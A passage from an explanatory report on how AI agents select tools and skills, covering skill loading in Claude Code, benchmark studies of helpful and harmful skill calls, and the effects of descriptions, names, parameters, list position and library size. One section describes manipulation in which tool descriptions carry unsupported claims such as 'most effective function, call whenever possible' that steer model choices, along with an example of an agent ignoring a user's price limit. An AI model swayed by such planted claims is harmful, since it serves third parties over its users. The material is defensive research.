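Deleting a skill during a session doesn't remove instructions that have already loaded. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it reattaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill it has used, starting with the most recently used, up to a combined 25,000 tokens.

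Some skills hand their work to a second agent, which usually runs in the background. Claude Code's `/rewind` command, which restores files to an earlier state, doesn't undo all of that agent's edits. A user who notices late that such a skill was called by mistake may have to reverse the remaining edits through the project's version history.

### How often skills change the outcome

Chen and colleagues' *Skill or Skip?* measured how much difference skills make by running the same tasks with and without them. The 513 pairs of runs covered ALFWorld, multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and Tau-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

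| Benchmark and model | Pairs | Better with skills | Worse with skills | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, Qwen3-14B | 124 | 21 | 6 | 97 |
| Berkeley, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 124 | 5 | 16 | 103 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 84 | 9 | 1 | 74 |
| Tau-bench, Qwen3-14B | 181 | 34 | 20 | 127 |
| All | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 43 (8.4%) | 401 (78.2%) |

Overall, skills helped more often than they hurt, but for Gemini they hurt three times as often as they helped. These totals are a rough guide because agents' behavior varies between attempts. The table doesn't compare two runs with skills off, which would show how many outcomes change by chance. It also compares runs with and without access to skills, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single call.

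In the harmful calls, agents picked skills about as closely related to the task as in the helpful ones. Chen and colleagues compared each task's instructions with the name and description of the skill the agent used. The average cosine similarity was 0.721 where skills improved the outcome and 0.719 where they worsened it. Keyword scores were also fairly close, at 4.58 and 4.19. Where skills made no clear difference, both scores were lower (0.703 and 3.62), although only the keyword difference was statistically significant. A cutoff on similarity would therefore do little to separate harmful calls from helpful ones.

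In one Berkeley task, a user wanted to buy 100 Apple shares at a set price of $150. With skills off, the agent placed the order correctly. With skills on, it called the `place_stock_order` skill, looked up the current price of $227.16 and tried to buy at that price, which the account couldn't cover. It then mistook an old, completed order for the new one and tried to cancel it. The choice of skill was plausible because the skill was meant for this kind of request, but the agent then didn't follow its instruction to keep any price limit the user had set.

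### Training a model to skip

An agent's success or failure at a task is a poor guide to which of its calls were useful. The agent with the tomato finished its task, so training that rewards success would also reward its useless calls to `heat_object`. Chen and colleagues developed SelSkill, a method that compares calling a skill with skipping it at the same moment.

SelSkill first looks for points where the model was unsure what to write next. It measures this by entropy,

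$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token $v$. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, $H$ is 0.69. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.03, as in the release example, $H$ is only 0.13.

The researchers continued the task twice from each of the most uncertain points, once with the skill and once without it. They preferred the continuation that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did, and discarded the pair if both failed. Training then made the preferred continuation more probable relative to the other, counting only the first three turns after the split. They also trained the model on pairs of complete runs, one successful and one failed, so that it would not neglect the overall task.

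| Benchmark and model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Success after training | Skill calls per task, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 0.58, 0.59 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 78.9% | 75.8% | 86.7% | 2.55, 0.44 |
| Berkeley, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% | 0.73, 1.01 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with skills than without them until training led it to call them less often. On the Berkeley tasks, the trained model called skills more often and still did better, so the training did more than discourage calls. The share of calls that ran without an error also rose, from 71% to 100% for the 8-billion model and from 44% to 74% on the Berkeley tasks. These percentages don't show whether the tasks needed the calls.

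Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice at the tasks. On the Berkeley benchmark, success in runs where the agent called no skill rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, although these runs may not have covered the same tasks before and after training. But training only on pairs of complete runs left the 8-billion-parameter model at 75.0%, no better than before, which suggests that the comparisons at individual decisions contributed.

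A prompt discouraging unnecessary calls cut the 8-billion-parameter model's calls from 2.55 to 1.41 per task, but its success rate fell from 75.8% to 71.9%. Giving it an explicit option to skip a call lowered the success rate to 70.3%. The model evidently had trouble telling which calls were unnecessary.

The trained Berkeley model also improved on tasks and skills it had not practised with, but only slightly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it looked up well-known subjects in Wikipedia 57% of the time instead of 78%, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 58.4% to 60.2%. On Tau-bench, its average success rate rose from 39.6% to 41.4%. Chen and colleagues trained only Qwen3 models, which are much weaker than today's best models, and they note that their benchmarks don't fully capture actions with irreversible effects.

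### What a more capable model could infer

This problem may shrink as models improve. A new colleague given a one-line description of a tool doesn't usually need to be told that "don't deploy yet" means no deployment, or that putting a tomato on a microwave doesn't involve cooking it. A better model should need less explanation too. Such a model could probably have avoided several of the failures above, because the agent already had everything it needed in its context, including the user's $150 limit and the fact that the lamp was still on the desk.

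A more careful model might have avoided even the CircleCI failure. The command-line program had listed Yohannan's organisations in the same session, and that list conflicted with the skill's directions. The model could have noticed the conflict, or tried the web address before sending her to it.

However, better inference only helps if the model has relevant information to infer from. Suppose a team agrees in a meeting not to release anything this week, and nobody writes it down. On Thursday, a programmer who missed the meeting tells the agent "ship it". The description of `deploy`, the conversation and the test results may be the same as in a week when releases are fine, so the model would have no basis for treating the two weeks differently.

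A short calculation shows the limit. Take all the situations that look identical to the model, and let $q$ be the share in which the call is right. If the model makes the call with probability $p$, its error rate is

$$E=p(1-q)+(1-p)q$$

No choice of $p$ brings this error rate below the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. If the team is free to release in 95% of such cases, a model that always deploys is wrong 5% of the time, and a more intelligent model could not do better without more information.

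The model also has to weigh the harm of an unwanted deployment against the harm of a missed one. If deployment is right 95% of the time but an unwanted deployment is fifty times as harmful as a missed one, always deploying has an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while never deploying has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The model should then hold back even though deployment is usually right. A one-line description such as "Deploy the application to production" doesn't include how harmful each error is. A capable model can guess that deployments are risky, but not how much an unwanted one would harm this team.

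A good model can get more information by asking, provided it recognises that it should ask and the user knows the answer. The programmer who missed the meeting would have said yes. Yohannan could have declined the onboarding skill if Claude had asked before loading it, but Claude had no evidence in the conversation that she had forgotten about the plugin. An agent that asks before every call also loses much of the convenience of automatic invocation.

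Some of a user's preferences are also hard to infer because they change from day to day. Claude could previously start two of Claude Code's longer checks, `/verify` and `/code-review`, on its own. From version 2.1.215, Anthropic let only users start them, so that users control when the checks use time and tokens. Claude might correctly judge that a review would find something, but whether the review is worth the wait depends on the user's plans that day.

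More capable models may even make more unanticipated calls, because they can find uses for a tool that its developer never considered. Some of those calls would help the user, like the weather check for someone packing for Oslo, so inferring the developer's intent perfectly would not always lead to the best choice.

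## How names and descriptions change which tool is called

A developer's first decision about when a tool runs is how to describe it, but its name and parameters matter too. In experiments, adding one sentence to a description shifted most calls from one tool to an otherwise identical copy.

### What a description needs to contain

A good description covers what the tool does, when to use it and when not to. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the literature on software documentation to set a fuller standard for MCP tools. Under this standard, a description should be short, match what the code does, state the tool's purpose and when an agent should call it, and cover parameters, results, errors and side effects.

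Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service agent a tool named `issue_refund`. The table lists three possible descriptions of the tool, each with requests for which the agent would probably call it or fail to call it.

| Version | Description | Attracts | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Handles order adjustments." | "Change my delivery address" | "I want my money back" |
| Over-broad | "Use for any problem with an order or payment." | "Where is my parcel?" and "How long do refunds take?" | Very few refund requests |
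| Bounded | "Returns the payment for a delivered order to the customer's card. Use when the customer asks for their money back. Do not use for questions about refund policy, or for orders that have not shipped (use `cancel_order`)." | "My kettle arrived broken and I want my money back" | "My kettle arrived broken. What can you do?" |

The vague version can cause both wrong calls and missed calls, since "adjustments" could include a change of address and doesn't clearly include a refund. The over-broad version catches nearly every refund request, but a customer who only asks about a parcel might get a payment. The bounded version also names the tool to use for unshipped orders, but the agent may not consider a refund unless the customer asks for one, which the shop may or may not want. The developer can run trigger tests, which use sample requests that should and shouldn't start the tool,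 to see how a model interprets these limits.

The length of a description also matters, because Claude Code cuts off each skill's entry in its listing at 1,536 characters, or roughly 250 words. The limit covers the description and the optional `when_to_use` field, which holds trigger phrases and example requests and is added after the description. Anthropic advises putting the main use first. If a developer leaves the exclusions until the end of a long entry, the model may never see them and may call the skill for tasks it was meant to exclude. If there is no description, Claude Code uses the first paragraph of the skill's instructions, which the author may have written for a model that has already chosen the skill.

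Many published descriptions are poor. Among 10,831 MCP servers, Wang and colleagues found 3,449 that gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 that didn't describe what a tool returns. When they varied descriptions in controlled tests, a clear statement of function had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%). When several servers did the same job, 72% of the time models chose one that met the standard, compared with a baseline of 20%.

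### Claims that attract more calls

Models call a tool more often when its description is better, but also when the description makes empty claims. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with one tool that could solve it. They gave the model two copies of the tool, edited the description of one, and ran each task with the copies in both orders. They compared how often the model called each copy correctly.

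| Change to one copy's description | GPT-4.1, edited to original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited to original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that it is the most effective function and that models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| Usage example | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
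| Longer wording | 1.3 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| All of these, plus "Trusted by OpenAI." | 12.2 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |

A usage example, which could help a model use the tool, had much less effect than an unsupported claim that the tool was the best. The claim also worked on all ten models in a wider test, most strongly on o4-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers. o4-mini called tools with that claim over 17 times as often as their competitors, so reasoning before a call is evidently not enough to protect against such claims.

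The wording made little difference to whether the model completed the task. GPT-4.1 called at least one copy correctly in 78.9% of cases when a description claimed its tool was the best, and in 81.0% when the copies were identical. However, every task needed the tool, so the experiment couldn't test whether "whenever possible" also leads to unnecessary calls. That seems likely, since following the phrase literally means calling the tool even when it isn't needed.

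### Position in the list

With two identical copies, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for such preferences among real tools. They assembled ten groups of five tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list, so that each tool came first once. They measured how far the choices were from an even split:

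$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of tools and $P_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. With five tools, $\delta$ is 0 if they share the calls equally and 0.8 if one tool gets them all. The researchers calculated $\delta$ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list. A model that always chose the first tool in the list would score 0 by tool and 0.8 by position, because the rotation puts each tool first equally often.

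| Model | Imbalance by tool | Imbalance by position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A score of 0.37 would result if one tool received 57% of the calls and the other four split the rest evenly. The first four models in the table and DeepSeek tended to favour the same tools, so a tool that one of them rarely calls will often get few calls from the others too.

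The best predictor of a tool's share of the choices was how similar its description was to the request, but the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, including this similarity, explained less than 40% of the variation. Replacing descriptions with random text shifted the choices far more than replacing names did, but the choices stayed uneven even after the researchers had scrambled almost everything meaningful. Part of the preference may come from training, and a developer can't correct that part by rewriting a description. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text about one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

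Their remedy was to have a second model list the tools capable of the task, and then pick one at random. The second model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to providers, but it suits users only if the tools are interchangeable. If one weather service is cheaper or more reliable, the agent should use that one.

### Results on newer models

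These experiments used models that are now old, but some of the effects also appear in newer ones. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. The models chose among two, three or five tools for everyday tasks such as sending an email. In the main comparisons, every tool could do the job, and the tools differed in only one way: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters.

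To separate the effect of an edit from the effect of position, Li and colleagues fitted this model to the choices:

$$P(\text{tool } i)=\frac{\exp(\beta x_i+\gamma_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta x_j+\gamma_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the more common name or parameters, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's position. When two tools are in equally good positions and only one has the edit, the edit multiplies that tool's odds of being chosen over the other by $e^\beta$.

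Parameters had the largest effect. Among the statistically clear results with three tools, the median size of $\beta$ was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46. For server names, it was 1.48, which multiplies them by about 4.4. Descriptions that explained the parameters or results had a clear effect in 21 of the 30 combinations of task and model, always in favour of the fuller description. Tool names had weak and inconsistent effects.

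One of these edits renamed an email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id`. In two-tool comparisons, this cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, whereas the requests contained email addresses. If so, the models made a sensible inference from limited information, and the new parameter name was misleading even though the tool's description hadn't changed.

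*BiasBusters* found that parameters mattered least, but Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text explaining each parameter, while Li and colleagues renamed or regrouped the parameters themselves. Li and colleagues also compared a short description with a fuller one, but both were accurate, so their results don't show that parameters matter more than a wrong or missing description.

Position still affected which tool models chose in 2026. When tools differed only in name, models often chose the first. In some comparisons, position alone determined Qwen3.7-Plus's choice. But when the task included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a parameter for that, all five models chose that tool even when it came second. So position seems to matter most when the tools don't differ in a way that is relevant to the request. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could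 and set it to the minimum for Gemini, so they didn't test how these models choose after longer reasoning.

### Renaming tools to suit a model

Names matter more for small models, which companies use for simple subtasks or on devices with little computing power. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on RoTBench, a tool-use benchmark. When a few letters in the tools' names were wrong or missing, the share of correct selections fell from 58.1% to 37.1%, even though the descriptions were intact.

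They sorted the model's selection errors into three types:

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Writes a plausible name that isn't in the library | Calls `weather_lookup` when the tool is `get_weather` |
| Confusion of similar functions | Picks a real tool that does something close to the task | Calls `send_sms` to send an email |
| Misread request | Picks a real tool unrelated to the task | Calls `create_user` to delete an account |

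When an agent invents a tool name, the call usually fails because the harness has no such function to run. The other two errors are wrong selections.

Their method, PA-Tool, replaces each name with one the model would tend to produce itself. It gives the model a tool's description and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. For each suggestion $s_i$, it counts how many of the others have nearly the same spelling:

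$$\phi(s_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\left[d(s_i,s_j)\le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

The distance $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. Each pair within the limit adds 1 to the count. PA-Tool picks the name with the highest count, on the theory that similar names appeared often in the model's training data. It changes the tools' names but not their descriptions. For example, it renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into lettering made of keyboard characters, to `ascii_converter`.

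| Task | Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool (RoTBench) | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 68.6% |
| Choose several tools | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| Recognise that no tool fits | Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 60.6% |
| Choose several tools | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Tell similar tools apart | GPT-4.1 mini | 79.6% | 80.5% |
| Tell similar tools apart | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 79.9% |

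For Llama 3.1 8B, renaming cut invented names by 80%, confusion between similar functions by 24% and misread requests by 19%. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified the errors, so the boundaries between these types are approximate. Larger models generally gained less, and some scores fell. In simulated customer service, where an agent must finish a whole task, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

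The new names were also easier for people to understand. Three annotators with software experience preferred them in just over half of their judgements and the originals in about a tenth.

A developer can also prevent invented names by restricting the model's output to names in the library. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct selections on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%. But the restriction can make a model choose a tool when none fits. Qwen2.5-3B recognised such cases 83.6% of the time without the restriction and 60.9% with it, although two of the other three models Lee and colleagues tested got better at recognising them.

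### Descriptions written by interested parties

Third-party providers may also want their tools to run as often as possible, which can conflict with what the developer and the user want. A provider that charges per request, for example, earns more when agents choose its tool. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the competition to be a computer's default browser. In the paper's tests, harmless-looking text raised the average selection rate of targeted skills from 15.2% to 63.5%.

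The model can't check a tool's description against the tool's code. Faghih and colleagues therefore suggest giving models a separate record of how each tool has behaved in past use, kept by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents.

Registries, the public sites where people find skills, can also check descriptions and instructions before anyone installs a skill. ClawHub's *skill invocation* page includes an audit of a skill that helps an agent choose among its other skills. NVIDIA's security scanner, SkillSpector, reported six "Vague Triggers" problems and rated four as high severity. Most concerned the rule "if in doubt, use it", which makes the agent run a skill when it should perhaps run none. Another problem was that the skill looks for trigger phrases anywhere in a message, so ordinary wording can select a skill by accident.

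Whether "if in doubt, use it" is a bad rule depends on how much harm an unwanted call could do. ClawHub advises requiring clarification or confirmation before the agent invokes skills that edit files, publish content, deploy code or affect accounts. The skill consists only of instructions, so an ordinary malware scan would not have caught the issue, and all 63 security vendors in the accompanying VirusTotal check rated it clean.

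## What happens when more skills are installed

Developers usually test a skill alone or with a few others, but a user may have hundreds installed. A good skill tends to help when the agent has few others to choose from. *SkillsBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of technical tasks that Song and Wei used, reports that skills written for the tasks raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. With a larger library, agents lose part of that gain, mostly because they stop using the skills that would have helped.

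### Skill shadowing

Song and Wei measured the loss with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a task for a model only if each skill supplied by the task's author raised that model's pass rate by at least 4 percentage points when tried alone. This left 38 of the 176 task-model pairs, 21 for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet. They ran each pair with only its helpful skills, and then with those skills inside libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. The largest library held the skills for all 88 tasks, so the distractors were skills meant for other tasks. The experiment took 2,545 runs.

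| Skills in the library | Fall in pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 points | 2 to 15 |
| 102 | 14 points | 9 to 19 |
| 202 | 21 points | 15 to 27 |

Song and Wei report a 21% drop, meaning 21 percentage points. Their published rates imply that agents passed about 47% of the time with only the helpful skills installed and about 27% of the time with 202 skills installed, so the pass rate fell by more than two-fifths.

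An agent's performance would probably suffer less in everyday work than in the experiment, which included only tasks that the skills helped with. Overlooking a skill does no harm when the skill wouldn't have helped.

Song and Wei call the main cause skill shadowing, in which distractors lead the agent to use one of them, or no skill at all, instead of the helpful skill. They borrow the term from programming, where one variable can hide another.

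### Splitting the loss in two

A larger skill library could lower the pass rate in two ways. The agent might choose a less suitable skill, or the longer list of descriptions might make it do the task less well even when it chooses a suitable one. Song and Wei call the second effect context overhead.

To separate the two, they sort the runs into three groups: those where the agent invoked only helpful skills ($o$), no skill ($n$), or at least one distractor ($m$). Let $\pi$ be a group's share of the runs and $\rho$ its pass rate. A star marks the small library, which has no distractors. The overall pass rates are

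$$p^*=\pi_n^*\rho_n^*+\pi_o^*\rho_o^*$$

$$p=\pi_n\rho_n+\pi_m\rho_m+\pi_o\rho_o$$

Now imagine an agent that chooses as it would with the small library but works as it does with the large one. Its pass rate would be $\pi_n^*\rho_n+\pi_o^*\rho_o$. Adding and subtracting that term splits the loss exactly:

$$p^*-p=\underbrace{\pi_n^*(\rho_n^*-\rho_n)+\pi_o^*(\rho_o^*-\rho_o)}_{\text{context overhead}}+\underbrace{(\pi_n^*-\pi_n)\rho_n+(\pi_o^*-\pi_o)\rho_o-\pi_m\rho_m}_{\text{skill shadowing}}$$

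The overhead term keeps the agent's choices fixed and changes how well it works. The shadowing term does the opposite. These are the rounded figures for both models together:

| Skills the agent invoked | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| None | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |
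| At least one distractor | 0% | 8.9% | n/a | about 9% |

Context overhead is 0.12 × (0.12 − 0.07) + 0.88 × (0.52 − 0.45), or about 0.07. Shadowing is (0.12 − 0.385) × 0.07 + (0.88 − 0.526) × 0.45 − 0.089 × 0.09, or about 0.13. Song and Wei report 0.07 and 0.14, and the difference is due to rounding. By this calculation, shadowing, or worse choices, accounts for about two-thirds of the loss.

The confidence interval for shadowing runs from 6 to 26 percentage points, so the effect is probably real. For context overhead, it runs from −13 to 25 points. Song and Wei conclude that overhead is small, but an overhead of 25 points, more than the whole measured loss, would also fit the data. They also argue that overhead can't exceed 7 points, because it is a weighted average of two falls in pass rate, the larger of which is 7 points. But that larger fall is also an estimate, and its confidence interval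 reaches 34 points.

In runs with only helpful skills, the pass rate for both models together was 52% with the small library, then 44%, 45% and 45% as the library grew. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the rate falls steadily.

The evidence is weaker still for Sonnet alone. At 202 skills, Haiku lost an estimated 17 points to shadowing (interval 2 to 37) and 9 to overhead. Sonnet lost an estimated 4 points to shadowing (−4 to 15) and 11 to overhead (−16 to 40), so overhead was the larger loss, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Even Sonnet's total loss of 15 points is uncertain, because one analysis gives an interval of 6 to 24 while another, which resamples the tasks as well as the runs, gives −11 to 41. The claim that choice is the main bottleneck therefore depends mostly on Haiku's results.

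The three groups also contain different tasks. With 202 skills, Sonnet passed 51% of the runs in which it used only helpful skills, but 80% of the ten runs in which it used none. With 52 and 102 skills, it passed every run in which it used none. Sonnet probably ignored the skills on tasks it could already do, rather than doing better because it ignored them. Some of the difference between the groups therefore comes from the tasks, so the algebra makes the split look cleaner than it is.

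### Agents that stop using skills

The term "shadowing" suggests an agent that picks the wrong skill, but that was the less common failure. The share of runs in which agents used only helpful skills fell by 35.4 points, from 88.0% to 52.6%. Of those, 26.5 points went to runs with no skill at all and only 8.9 to runs with a distractor. Three-quarters of the shift therefore consisted of missed calls, and the two models differed sharply:

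| Model and library | Only helpful skills | At least one distractor | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, helpful skills only | 80.9% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, helpful skills only | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped using skills, while Sonnet kept using them and more often chose the wrong one. A developer could find Sonnet's errors by checking the log for unexpected skills. Haiku's errors leave no entry, so to find them the developer would have to know which skill the agent should have used.

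The clearest wrong choice was in the mario-coin-counting task, where agents invoked `video-frame-extraction` instead of the three skills the task's author had supplied (`ffmpeg`, `image_editing` and `object_counter`). Song and Wei report 26 such runs in their introduction but 51 in a table for the 202-skill library.

The count of 51 can't come from that library alone. Its 494 runs are divided among 38 pairs, which gives 13 runs per pair and 26 for a task that both models attempted. The table's five entries also add up to 109 runs, but agents invoked a distractor in only about 44 runs at that size and about 136 across all three enlarged libraries. The most likely explanation is that the table combines the three sizes and that the 26 runs are the ones with 202 skills, though Song and Wei don't say so.

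If that is right, 88 of the 136 runs come from two tasks, mario-coin-counting and one on finding the causes of unusual trends. Wrong choices would then come mostly from a few pairs of overlapping descriptions, which a developer could find and rewrite.

Some of the distractors may have been useful. Song and Wei tested the skills each task's author had supplied and counted all the others as distractors. A skill for extracting frames from a video, for example, might well help an agent count the coins in one. Agents passed only 8% of the runs in which they invoked distractors and no helpful skill, but those runs came from a small set of tasks that may have been harder to begin with.

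### Similar skills or too many skills

A larger library gives an agent more skills to read through and is more likely to contain several that look alike. Li (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Li first tested whether one agent with a few skills could do the work of several agents that exchange messages. On three benchmarks it could, with about half the tokens. Li then asked how far the library could grow.

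The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current models, and artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Each request had one correct skill, and the model only had to name it. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\alpha}{1+(N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in a very small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply accuracy falls. The fitted $\kappa$ was about 92 skills for GPT-4o mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

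The fitted accuracy curve falls smoothly as skills are added, although Li describes a phase transition in which accuracy holds up to a critical size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o mini, the curve is steepest at around 42 skills, where accuracy is already down to about 77%, and it doesn't change abruptly at $\kappa = 92$. $\kappa$ is not a safe limit for developers, since half the choices are wrong by then.

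Similarity may explain most of the decline. Li built the libraries from a pool of 200 skills, five for each of 40 kinds of task, so the larger libraries contain more skills of the same kind. Suppose a model always recognised the right kind of skill and then guessed among the skills of that kind in the library. Its expected accuracy would be the number of kinds represented divided by the number of skills, which is easy to calculate for a random library:

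| Skills in the library | GPT-4o mini, from the fitted curve | Right kind, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 90% | 83% |
| 50 | about 72% | 61% |
| 100 | about 45% | 39% |
| 200 | about 20% | 20% |

The match shows that near-duplicates alone could produce a curve like Li's, without any limit on how many skills a model can handle, though it doesn't prove that the models were guessing.

In another of Li's experiments, both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, although the library was the same size. When each of ten skills had two similar competitors, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o mini 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three.

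Li also put each skill's full instructions in the prompt, at lengths from about 30 to 300 tokens, and found no clear effect on accuracy. This result fits Song and Wei's view that similar options do more harm than extra text, at least when the agent is choosing a skill.

Li's remedy is hierarchical routing, in which the model first chooses a group of skills and then a skill within it. OpenAI's namespaces work on the same principle. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, routing raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

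Part of that gain might not matter in practice. Each group held three near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one of them counted as correct. A user who wants a total could presumably use any of the three. The groups were also tidier than those in a real library, where a skill may belong in two groups, which makes the first choice harder.

### Choosing from 34,198 real skills

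Real skill libraries are less orderly. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 published skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, running each task three times in every setting. They started with the easiest conditions and gradually made them more realistic.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
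| The task's own skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same skills, but the agent chooses | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The same skills plus distractors, five in total | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five found by searching a collection that includes the task's own skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five found by searching a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's pass rate fell by about 12 points between the first and third rows, although every skill it needed was available throughout. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all of the task's own skills in 49% of runs, but only 31% with distractors. These failures are mainly missed calls, like Haiku's.

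The third row involves only five skills. SkillsBench tasks typically come with two or three of their own, so just a few distractors lowered Claude's pass rate by almost 8 points. Liu and colleagues found those distractors by searching for skills relevant to the task, which made them closer competitors than an average skill. Developers therefore can't assume that a small library is safe. But Qwen's score rose slightly when the researchers added distractors, so the effect did not appear at every step.

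Loading the right skill also doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it well. A third model, Kimi K2.5, loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs when it could choose only from the task's own skills. Its pass rate was 38.9%, about the same as when it was told to load every skill (38.5%).

Claude's score dropped a few more points when it had to search for skills. In the best search method, the agent wrote several queries and inspected the results before settling on a list. Its top five still included only 65.5% of the skills written for the task, compared with 26.6% for keyword search alone.

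After the researchers removed the tasks' own skills from the collection, the remaining skills helped little. Compared with having no skills, Claude scored 3 points higher, Kimi 2 points lower and Qwen 1 point lower. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. But with 252 runs per setting, gaps this small could easily be chance. Each model also ran in a different harness, and the harness also affects how often an agent loads skills.

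A large collection of skills can still help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind, searching the collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4%. The rate reached 65.5% when Claude first attempted each task and then rewrote the skills it had found to suit that task. On SkillsBench, the same procedure raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the task's own skills. When it didn't, rewriting made no real difference (38.4% and 37.9%). Rewriting also requires an extra attempt at every task.

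### Shortlists that exclude almost nothing

If similar skills interfere with each other, an obvious remedy is to show the model fewer of them. Developers often judge a shortlist by its success rate, the share of requests for which it contains at least one suitable tool. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate rises as the list gets longer, however poor the search, and reaches 100% when the list contains the whole library.

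They therefore compare the success rate with that of a random shortlist of the same length. If $R$ of the $N$ tools suit a request and the shortlist shows $K$ of them, a random list contains at least one suitable tool with probability

$$P_{\text{rand}}=1-\frac{\binom{N-R}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $K$ tools are unsuitable. The score, called bits over random, is

$$\text{BoR}=\log_2\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}$$

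where $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the success rate of the actual search. Each bit means that the search succeeds twice as often relative to chance. Their example is an agent with 58 tools, of which four suit the request:

| Tools shown | Success rate of a random list | Highest possible score |
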